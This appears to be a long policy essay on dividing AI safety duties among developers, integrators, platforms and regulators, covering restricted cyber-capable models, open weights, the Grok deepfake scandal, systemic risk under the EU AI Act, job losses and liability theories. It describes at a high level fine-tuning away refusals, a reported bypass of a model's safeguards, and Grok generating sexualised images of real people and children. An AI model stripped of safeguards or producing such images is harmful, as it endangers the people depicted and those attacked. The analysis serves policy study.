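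Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the demonstration and said it had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for such narrow failures would halt nearly all new releases. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the government had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it had lifted the remaining controls by 1 July. The government could withdraw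 the models within hours because they were hosted, but every legitimate customer also lost access.

Whether the restrictions were worth this trouble depends on how much Mythos Preview added to what attackers could already do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside assessment published in June, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

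The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so people may simply have been searching harder. In curl, a heavily checked software library that earlier AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Restricting the model therefore probably delayed the exploitation of flaws more than their discovery.

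The delay was bound to be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Its own cheaper models have also caught up. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. If the test has stayed comparable, Anthropic now widely sells a model that, without its safeguards, has far more of the cyberattack ability that led the company to keep Mythos Preview off the market.

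Anthropic still reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and runs separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Matching permissions to professions makes sense because biologists rarely need help with hacking. But vetting an organisation cannot guarantee the intentions of everyone who works there, so monitoring is still necessary after approval.

### The dispute over open weights

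Developers that publish a model's weights lose control of it. Refusal training then offers little protection, because one skilled person can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered version with people who could not have done it themselves. A download site can remove that version, but anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere.

Supporters of open weights can point to the Fable case. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own machines in June would not have lost access to it over a dispute between a developer and a government. It would not have had to let the developer keep its traffic for 30 days, and its biologists would not have been switched to a weaker model. Researchers are also free to study open models, which can lead to better safeguards.

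Much of the disagreement is about what an open model adds to the means that a malicious person already has. Epoch AI cites the start-up AISLE, which claims that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, keeping that model closed did less to hide those flaws than one might think, and defenders without an invitation to Project Glasswing already had a useful tool. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it unprompted in a large program, and exploiting it is a further step. The argument that an open model adds little is therefore weakest when its abilities exceed those of every other widely available model. A developer could wait until defenders have had time to use a new ability before publishing weights that have it, although a rival might not wait. (The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part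 of its duties.)

Safeguards that survive modification would narrow the dispute. Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) listed an experimental measure: training models so that harmful fine-tuning is impractical but ordinary adaptation is still possible. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the original training data. They removed text about biological threats, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

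The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it came with the request, for example from a search tool. Filtering therefore does more to keep a model from supplying dangerous knowledge than to keep it from helping someone who already has the documents. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. The method looks much less promising for hacking, where the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same.

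### Integrators and platforms

An integrator can block uses that a developer must allow. For example, the maker of a homework helper can disable the editing of strangers' photographs without inconveniencing many pupils. But a person looking for a way to do harm can choose among all the products built on a model, so one integrator that fails to block a harmful use may be enough, even if 99 others block it. A developer can close this gap by requiring filters as a condition of access or by filtering all traffic itself.

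Social media platforms can intervene when the output spreads. They can remove an abusive image without knowing which model produced it, even if it came from a private copy of a model. But by then someone has already made the image, and others may have saved it. Many kinds of misuse, such as targeted email fraud, never pass through these platforms.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used the AI chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs. One corporate group held most of the relevant roles, as model developer, integrator and platform. xAI developed Grok and had bought the social network X in 2025. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that X embedded a version of the model in its platform, which gave many more people the means to make deepfakes.

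Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people with simple text prompts, and how it undressed children and put them in sexualised positions. She cites the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly reported on a study by the research group AI Forensics, which drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. "Minimal attire" is a much broader category than child sexual abuse, and some of those images may have been lawful.

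Since simple prompts were enough, this looks more like missing safeguards than skilled users defeating good ones. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. Her article is an opinion piece, and some of the claims it repeats come from undecided lawsuits.

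xAI and X had several chances to prevent the harm. As the developer, xAI could have trained Grok to refuse sexualised edits of real people and filtered the images before releasing them. As the integrator, X could have kept image editing out of a social network full of other people's photographs until those filters worked. As the platform, it could have removed the images and suspended the accounts that requested them. Because xAI and X belonged to the same group, they could hardly blame each other for withholding information or lacking control, as separate companies might have.

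The British and European authorities focused mainly on the platform. In the UK, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), opened on 12 January, concerns the company's duties as the provider of X under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is examining whether the company properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and whether it protected users from them. The case was still open as of Ofcom's 14 October update.

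The law firm Katten explains that the Act treats AI-generated content that users share on such a service like any other user content. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X dealt with an abusive image on its network. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that the regulator could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing an illegal image for a single user, because the Act did not cover that kind of generation.

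The EU used the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced on 26 January that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok, and whether X had sent it a special risk assessment before adding functions that critically changed X's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still pending when she wrote on 3 December. According to Nairametrics (2026), the images also prompted official action in Malaysia and Indonesia.

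The problem continued after the first scandal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok despite xAI's promises. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies generally that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

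The EU has since added a duty further upstream by amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems sold for this purpose and systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to stop them generating such material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

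Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than enforcing the old ones, and the slow progress of the Grok investigation lends her view some support. But the Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duties apply to very large platforms, so they would not cover the maker of a small nudification app. The new ban does, and it also applies to a general-purpose product whose maker never intended such images but took no reasonable steps to prevent them. Regulators and courts will have to decide which steps are reasonable. This is especially hard for open-weight image models, because users can remove any filter the maker supplies.

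## What makes a risk systemic, and who can act on it?

"Systemic risk" has two meanings in debates about general-purpose AI. In the 2023 map by Maham and Küspert, it means harm from the concentration of AI development in a few companies, from the values that widely used models share, and from adoption faster than society can adapt. These harms could occur even if every model were reliable and nobody misused one. In the EU's AI Act, it means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. One example is a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, which the map lists under misuse. If the few developers of reliable models all raised their prices, the harm would be systemic in the map's sense but probably not in the Act's.

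### The legal definition

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and contrasts it with the term's older use in finance, where it means the possible collapse of a financial system through interconnected failures. The Act's definition has four elements.

The Act defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can count. A systemic risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is the narrowest part of the definition, because a developer can argue that a harm isn't specific to those capabilities if much weaker models also cause it.

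The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or to society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, as when thousands of products inherit a fault from one model.

The Act gives examples of systemic risks in a recital, a numbered paragraph of its preamble that helps with interpretation but creates no duties. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110*, they include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and to "public and economic security", and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also mentions weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It treats misuse and poor reliability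 as factors that influence systemic risk, whereas the map gives each its own class.

The table compares the map's three systemic risks with the definition.

| Risk on the 2023 map | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the EU market? | Spreads across the value chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic concentration | Only indirectly: few companies can afford to train advanced models | Yes, through the models' reach | Yes, through prices and terms of access |
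| Ideological uniformity | Doubtful: small, cheap models can have the same effect | Possibly, through democratic processes | Yes, products inherit a model's values |
| Disruption from rapid adoption | Partly: a more capable model can do more of a person's job | Yes, if many people lose work | Yes, but employers decide how to use the products |

Disruption fits best. A regulator could also point to the recital's words about economic security, although the recital mentions neither employment nor competition. Concentration and uniformity fit only on a fairly loose reading of "specific".

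### Dependence on a few developers

Few companies can afford to train advanced models, so others that build products on these models depend on the developers for access. Open weights reduce this dependence, but Maham and Küspert point out that the original developer still decides what to disclose about the training, and that the model still needs computing power, often from a cloud company. In 2023 they described a field dominated by Meta, by Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, and by Alphabet and Anthropic, in which Alphabet had invested. Amazon, Google and Microsoft led the cloud market. They expected most of the financial benefits to go to the developers and to the companies that build applications. Poorer countries could fall further behind because they have less capital and rely more on labour-intensive industries.

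Chinese developers have since given customers more choice. In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that US businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. The models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

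An American developer that raises its prices now risks losing customers to a model that anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee nevertheless see a new dependence on Chinese models developing. State investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment became so common that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

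The comparison is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, without updates, if the developer later closes off new versions. The committees are also promoting a policy, since their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. They are more convincing about how hard these models are to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A business may therefore depend on a developer it has never heard of, which makes it hard to tell how concentrated the market is.

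Open weights can also reduce one kind of systemic risk while increasing the other. The committees report that in September an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The spread of Zhipu's model makes customers less dependent on a few American companies. But its release also adds to systemic risk in the EU sense, because cyberattack ability is among the examples in recital 110.

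### Do shared models make people more alike?

Developers decide how a model should handle contested questions, either by instructing the people who rate its answers during training or by writing a list of principles for it. Maham and Küspert argue that no neutral set of values exists, so a few companies make these choices for a huge number of users. When Maham and Küspert asked ChatGPT in 2023 why rent caps were bad, it gave only reasons against them, but it argued both sides when asked why rent caps were good.

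However, an influential model doesn't necessarily make opinions more uniform. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models, each from a different developer. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the policies, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The policy discussions shifted people's views, and the six models had very similar effects, but opinions didn't converge. The spread of ratings (standard deviation) rose by about 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

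A model can push many people in the same direction without bringing their views closer together. If everyone's rating rises by one point, the spread stays the same, but the higher average could still decide a close vote. Hewitt and colleagues think much of the influence may be beneficial, because views tended to move in the same directions as in earlier "deliberative polls", where citizens discussed the same proposals with balanced information and access to experts. Those discussions did narrow the spread of opinion. The chatbot conversations lasted ten minutes on average, so the experiment can't show what years of daily use would do.

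Other experiments have had mixed results on how easily chatbots change people's minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated with a chatbot barely changed their opinions, but the chatbot shifted its position a long way towards theirs. This is closer to another danger that Maham and Küspert described, an echo chamber in which the model confirms whatever the user already believes. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. When researchers told it which side to argue, opinions shifted towards that side. An integrator writes such instructions, so it may be able to reverse the effect of the values the developer trained into the model.

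The evidence that AI makes writing more uniform is stronger. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. People who let the model generate much of their text produced unusually similar essays, and their share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without the model. Essays by people who used it mainly for information or advice were about as varied as those written without it. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write, which would explain some of the neutrality.

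The researchers avoided this problem in another test. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them, using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students' revisions had changed the essays in many directions, but all three models shifted the content towards support for self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed a writer's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar. Competition between these three developers would therefore add little variety, just as switching suppliers does little to reduce errors that many models share.

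Individual writers may still be right to use a model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, who found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Writers can see the improvement in their own stories, but only someone who reads many of them would notice the loss of variety. Personalised assistants might help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that they can preserve differences between writers, whereas a shared assistant can draw everyone towards one style. On political questions, however, a personalised assistant could create the echo chambers that worried Maham and Küspert.

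### Disruption of the labour market

Governments can respond to a new technology by retraining workers, changing what schools teach and extending social benefits, but these measures take time. Maham and Küspert feared that AI would spread faster than governments could put them in place. Effects on jobs are the easiest to measure of the disruptions on their map.

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass report attributes the gap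 to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

The 1.5 million figure is a distance from a trend line, so it doesn't show what caused the gap. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports this. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) traces job losses in finance, insurance, information and professional services back to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also puts the start of the decline long before AI threatened widespread job losses.

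Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI isolates its effect better. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, for the new graduates most exposed to AI. Part of the fall came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most. The effect was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for top earners.

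These results may be compatible, because new graduates are a small part of most occupations and employers could stop hiring them without much effect on total employment. But the losses among low earners don't fit easily with the claim that office careers are disappearing. AI probably explains some of the missing white-collar jobs, but none of these studies shows how many.

### A first list of risks and remedies

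*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* was a first attempt to list large-scale risks systematically. Uuk and colleagues selected 86 of 1,781 documents and sorted the risks they found into 13 categories, with 50 contributing sources. The categories include loss of control, warfare, democracy, the environment and harm to animals. Economic concentration and job losses fit under "power" and "economy", and uniformity fits roughly under "irreversible change", which covers lasting damage to cultural norms and human relationships. The researchers observe that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, and they count unclear responsibility among the sources.

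This list is probably broader than the Act's definition of systemic risk. Uuk and colleagues adopted that definition, but their search terms included "societal harm", "structural risk" and "existential risk", which also bring up harms unrelated to the most advanced capabilities. They compiled the list through a rapid review, recording what others had written without judging whether any of the risks was plausible.

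Some of the same researchers then asked 76 experts about 27 measures that model developers could take (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*). The experts judged whether each measure would effectively reduce four risks from recital 110: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, compared with 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for independent audits before release. At least 91% of the experts considered every measure technically feasible.

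The survey measured expert opinion and did not test the measures. It also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise them, so it leaves out many reasons a measure might fail. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, came from industry. For societal systemic risks, the main limitation is that the survey didn't ask about market concentration or job losses. Audits can show whether a model helps people make weapons, but they don't prevent a model that passes from replacing junior staff.

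More recent work has not closed this gap for developers. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts effects on jobs as a systemic risk, but it reviews evidence and imposes no duties. Researchers have also consulted a larger group of 272 experts through a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds.

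### Harm without an obvious culprit

Suppose 150,000 employers each leave ten junior posts unfilled because a model can do the work. Together they remove 1.5 million jobs, but each employer's decision is small and lawful. The developer and the integrator sold products that worked, and the cloud company rented out its servers. An employer that filled its ten posts anyway would have higher costs than its rivals. All the employers may eventually run short of experienced staff because nobody trained beginners, but each can hope that the others will do the training.

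Companies can take some useful steps on their own. An integrator could design a writing assistant to comment on drafts instead of rewriting them, since in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the writing of people who used AI more lightly stayed varied. A deployer can keep a second supplier ready. A developer can publish the principles it trains into a model so that people can dispute them.

Public authorities have the stronger remedies. Competition authorities can block a merger or stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals, education ministries can change courses, and legislators can tax profits from AI and spend the money on people who lose work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to pay for new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A government can fund such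 jobs without proving that a particular company caused the losses.

This may seem a reason to leave these harms out of AI law altogether. Competition law already applies to AI companies, employment law to employers, and tax and education policy to everyone, regardless of the technology involved. The responsible authorities have powers and experience that a new AI regulator would need years to acquire. A developer also can't decide whom its customers hire, so a duty to prevent job losses would hold it responsible for other people's choices.

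Ordinary law is most useful against concentration, but it has gaps there too. EU competition law allows companies to hold a dominant position and forbids them only to abuse it. It would not stop thousands of companies from freely choosing the same model, or protect them if a foreign government cut off access to new versions. Employment law does less about the missing jobs, because EU employers must consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies but not when they simply hire fewer people. There is hardly any law against uniformity, and there probably shouldn't be, because a rule on how similar people's essays or opinions may become would damage free expression more than the models do.

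Authorities with suitable powers would still need to know who uses AI and for what, and developers hold much of this information. Edlich and Slok used data that Anthropic publishes on the use of its Claude models to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. A duty to publish such data would be easier to justify than a duty to protect jobs, because a developer can see how people use its hosted models but doesn't control whom employers hire.

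## On what grounds should a duty fall on one actor rather than another?

A duty to publish usage data should clearly fall on developers, but other duties are harder to place. The company that could have prevented a harm is sometimes not the one that caused it, and the company that profits from a product sometimes can't repair it. Assigning a duty in such cases requires a rule for choosing between the companies.

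### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson thought the usual answers distorted the idea of responsibility. Blaming whoever is in charge can punish someone who had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole organisation treats its most and least involved members alike.

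In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) prefers to examine each person's part, holding people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. An AI developer could easily make two of the excuses he rejects. The first is that if it hadn't published a model's weights, a rival would have published similar ones. The rival could argue the same, so accepting this excuse would leave nobody responsible. The second is that the developer couldn't have foreseen a particular accident. Thompson rejects this excuse if an executive should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely.

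Thompson was writing about individuals inside organisations, but most of his reasoning also applies to companies in a value chain. He concedes that the harm may be far greater than anything the people at fault can reasonably answer for, even when their faults are added together, and this limit applies to companies too.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her four barriers to accountability. The first is many hands. The others are the habits of treating software errors ("bugs") as unavoidable and of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms of service.

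Many people also shape the trained model itself. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests. On this view, saying that a model "went rogue" is a new way of blaming the computer. This is a useful correction, but causation alone is too broad a basis for assigning duties, because it includes thousands of people who could have done nothing about the harm, such as someone who once wrote a forum post. Singhal accepts that accountability should depend on each party's knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

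### The cheapest way to avoid a harm

The economic answer is based on preventing future accidents rather than on blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should therefore bear its cost, because it then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent.

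Suppose an AI product for lawyers invents court rulings, costing the 100 law firms that use it €500,000 a year in total. The firms could prevent the harm by checking every citation, at €2,000 per firm or €200,000 altogether. The integrator could add an automatic check against a legal database for €50,000. The developer could retrain the model for €5 million. If all three measures work equally well, the integrator should bear the duty.

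If the same fault affects 1,000 products built on the model, retraining costs €5,000 per product, a tenth of what each integrator would pay for its own check, so the duty should move to the developer. This is probably the best economic argument for upstream duties. It applies to faults that many products share and that the developer can repair once for all of them, but not to a fault that arises from one employer's hiring rule.

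A legislator rarely knows these costs, and the cheapest solution may combine partial measures by several parties. The argument also leaves out fairness. Someone could avoid sexualised edits of her photographs by never posting them, which costs no money, but few people would conclude that the duty is hers. Calabresi himself treated justice as a separate constraint on any system for reducing accident costs.

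### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Lawyers often combine several criteria. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four principles for dividing duties along the value chain and uses them to explain the Act's choices.

An actor's responsibility should grow with its control over the design or operation of the AI. The developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, and the deployer controls who uses the product and whether a person can intervene.

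Foreseeability is a ground for placing a duty on the party that can reasonably anticipate a harm. A developer can expect that a language model will produce some false statements, whereas a hospital is better placed to expect that its own doctors will rely too much on a diagnostic tool. Each should assess the risks it can foresee.

Under the benefit principle, which resembles the rule that polluters should pay, those who profit from AI should bear a matching share of the burden of making it safe. For example, a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the savings on oversight. Teichmann adds that if providers had all the duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it.

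Capability means having the expertise, resources and access to do what the duty requires. A developer can test a model for leaks of personal data far better than a customer can, but only a hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients.

Reed and colleagues arrive at a similar list: contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They leave out benefit. This is reasonable when deciding who should take a precaution, since earning money from a product doesn't enable a company to repair it. Benefit is a better reason for making a company pay for precautions or compensation.

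### A small firm alters an open-weight model

The four principles can place the same duty on different companies, so Teichmann is too optimistic in thinking that together they overburden nobody and let nobody evade responsibility.

Suppose a six-person company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on pharmacists' answers and sells it to pharmacies as a chatbot for questions about medicines. Some of the pharmacists' answers are bad. The chatbot passes the company's tests on medicines but starts giving dangerous advice on other subjects. Betley and colleagues produced a similar effect by fine-tuning models on insecure code.

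| Principle | Original developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Chose to publish the weights, but can't change the firm's copy | Chose the new training data and decides whether to sell the chatbot |
| Foreseeability | Could expect people to fine-tune the model, but not this product | Knows its customers, but may not expect the effect on other subjects |
| Benefit | Earns nothing from the chatbot, though free models may attract customers to its other services | Earns the revenue |
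| Capability | Can study how the model reacts to bad fine-tuning data | Can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but can't redo the original training |

Control and benefit mostly favour giving the duty to the firm, capability favours giving it to the developer, and foreseeability points partly to each. On control, Teichmann shifts the burden to whoever deploys an open model. His discussion of capability suggests that a small firm should document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while the original developer makes the fundamental improvements. In doubtful cases, he would ask who has both control over the relevant aspect of the model and the capability to address it, but here neither company has both.

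The law can avoid much of the conflict by assigning separate tasks instead of responsibility for the whole harm. Before publishing the weights, the developer had both control and capability, so it could have tested how easily fine-tuning damages the model and warned people about the results. Afterwards, only the firm could decide whether this chatbot was fit for sale. It should have asked both versions of the model some broad questions, which doesn't require a large research staff. Testing only the "narrower use", as Teichmann suggests, would have missed the fault.

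Being small is only a limited excuse for a firm. A company that can't afford a necessary test can still decide not to sell the product, and bad advice from a small company is just as dangerous to the person who follows it. Much lighter duties for small firms could also let large companies avoid their own duties by having small firms do the risky fine-tuning. But if neither company could have found the fault with reasonable tests, control and capability give no reason to hold one responsible rather than the other. Benefit may then be the best remaining ground for deciding who pays.

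### Duties that follow information and ability

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, puts less weight on control and none on benefit. It says a company should take on a risk-management task if it has the information or capability for "constructive action", or the opportunity to develop that capability. A company should also take on the task if it has substantially more information or ability than others in the value chain. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for developers of the most advanced models.

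Under this rule, developers should run the tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, identify foreseeable misuse, take precautions against it and inform companies downstream. Integrators and deployers should assess the risks of their own setting, ask for missing information and report serious faults upstream. A company that substantially extends a model by fine-tuning should consider following the guidance for developers too, because the new version may have abilities the original lacked.

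The medicines firm would therefore have to consider much broader testing than Teichmann's principle of capability suggests. The original developer would also have duties. Since published weights can't be recalled, Barrett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages or with restricted access.

Calabresi's argument places a duty on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, while the Berkeley rule can give several companies the same task. This duplicates some work but provides a second chance to catch a fault. The Berkeley rule also counts the opportunity to develop an ability, so a developer that could easily have learned to test for a fault is still responsible for doing so. If duties depended only on what a company already knew, a developer could escape them by not running tests.

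However, the rule treats each company's ability as given and doesn't account for how companies react to one another's duties. A developer may do less if it knows someone downstream has to make up the difference.

### How a weak downstream standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this reaction mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The players are a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and one or more specialists who adapt that model to particular fields. The technology has two attributes, performance and safety. Improving either costs money, and customers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer.

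The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer and the specialist then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer invests in performance and safety and passes the technology to the specialist, who improves it further. Either the developer or the specialist can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

A simpler version leaves out performance. If β₀ is the level of safety that the developer reaches and β₁ the final level, the profits are:

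- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine the two companies' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

In an example without regulation, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. The specialist adds 0.25 units of safety to whatever it receives, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason, so the product's safety reaches 0.50. If the developer contributed nothing, the product's safety would reach only 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue.

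Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.40. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.40. This costs 0.16 and its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.04. The developer gets 0.20 without spending anything, slightly more than the 0.19 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The table applies the same formulas to other standards.

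| Minimum safety | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Weak" here means below the level the companies would reach without regulation. A standard of 0.60 for the specialist alone does improve safety, but the developer takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues use the pair of standards in the last row to show that regulation can make the product safer and both companies richer. Both companies would gain from a deal to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking it. A legal minimum for both removes that temptation, which may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

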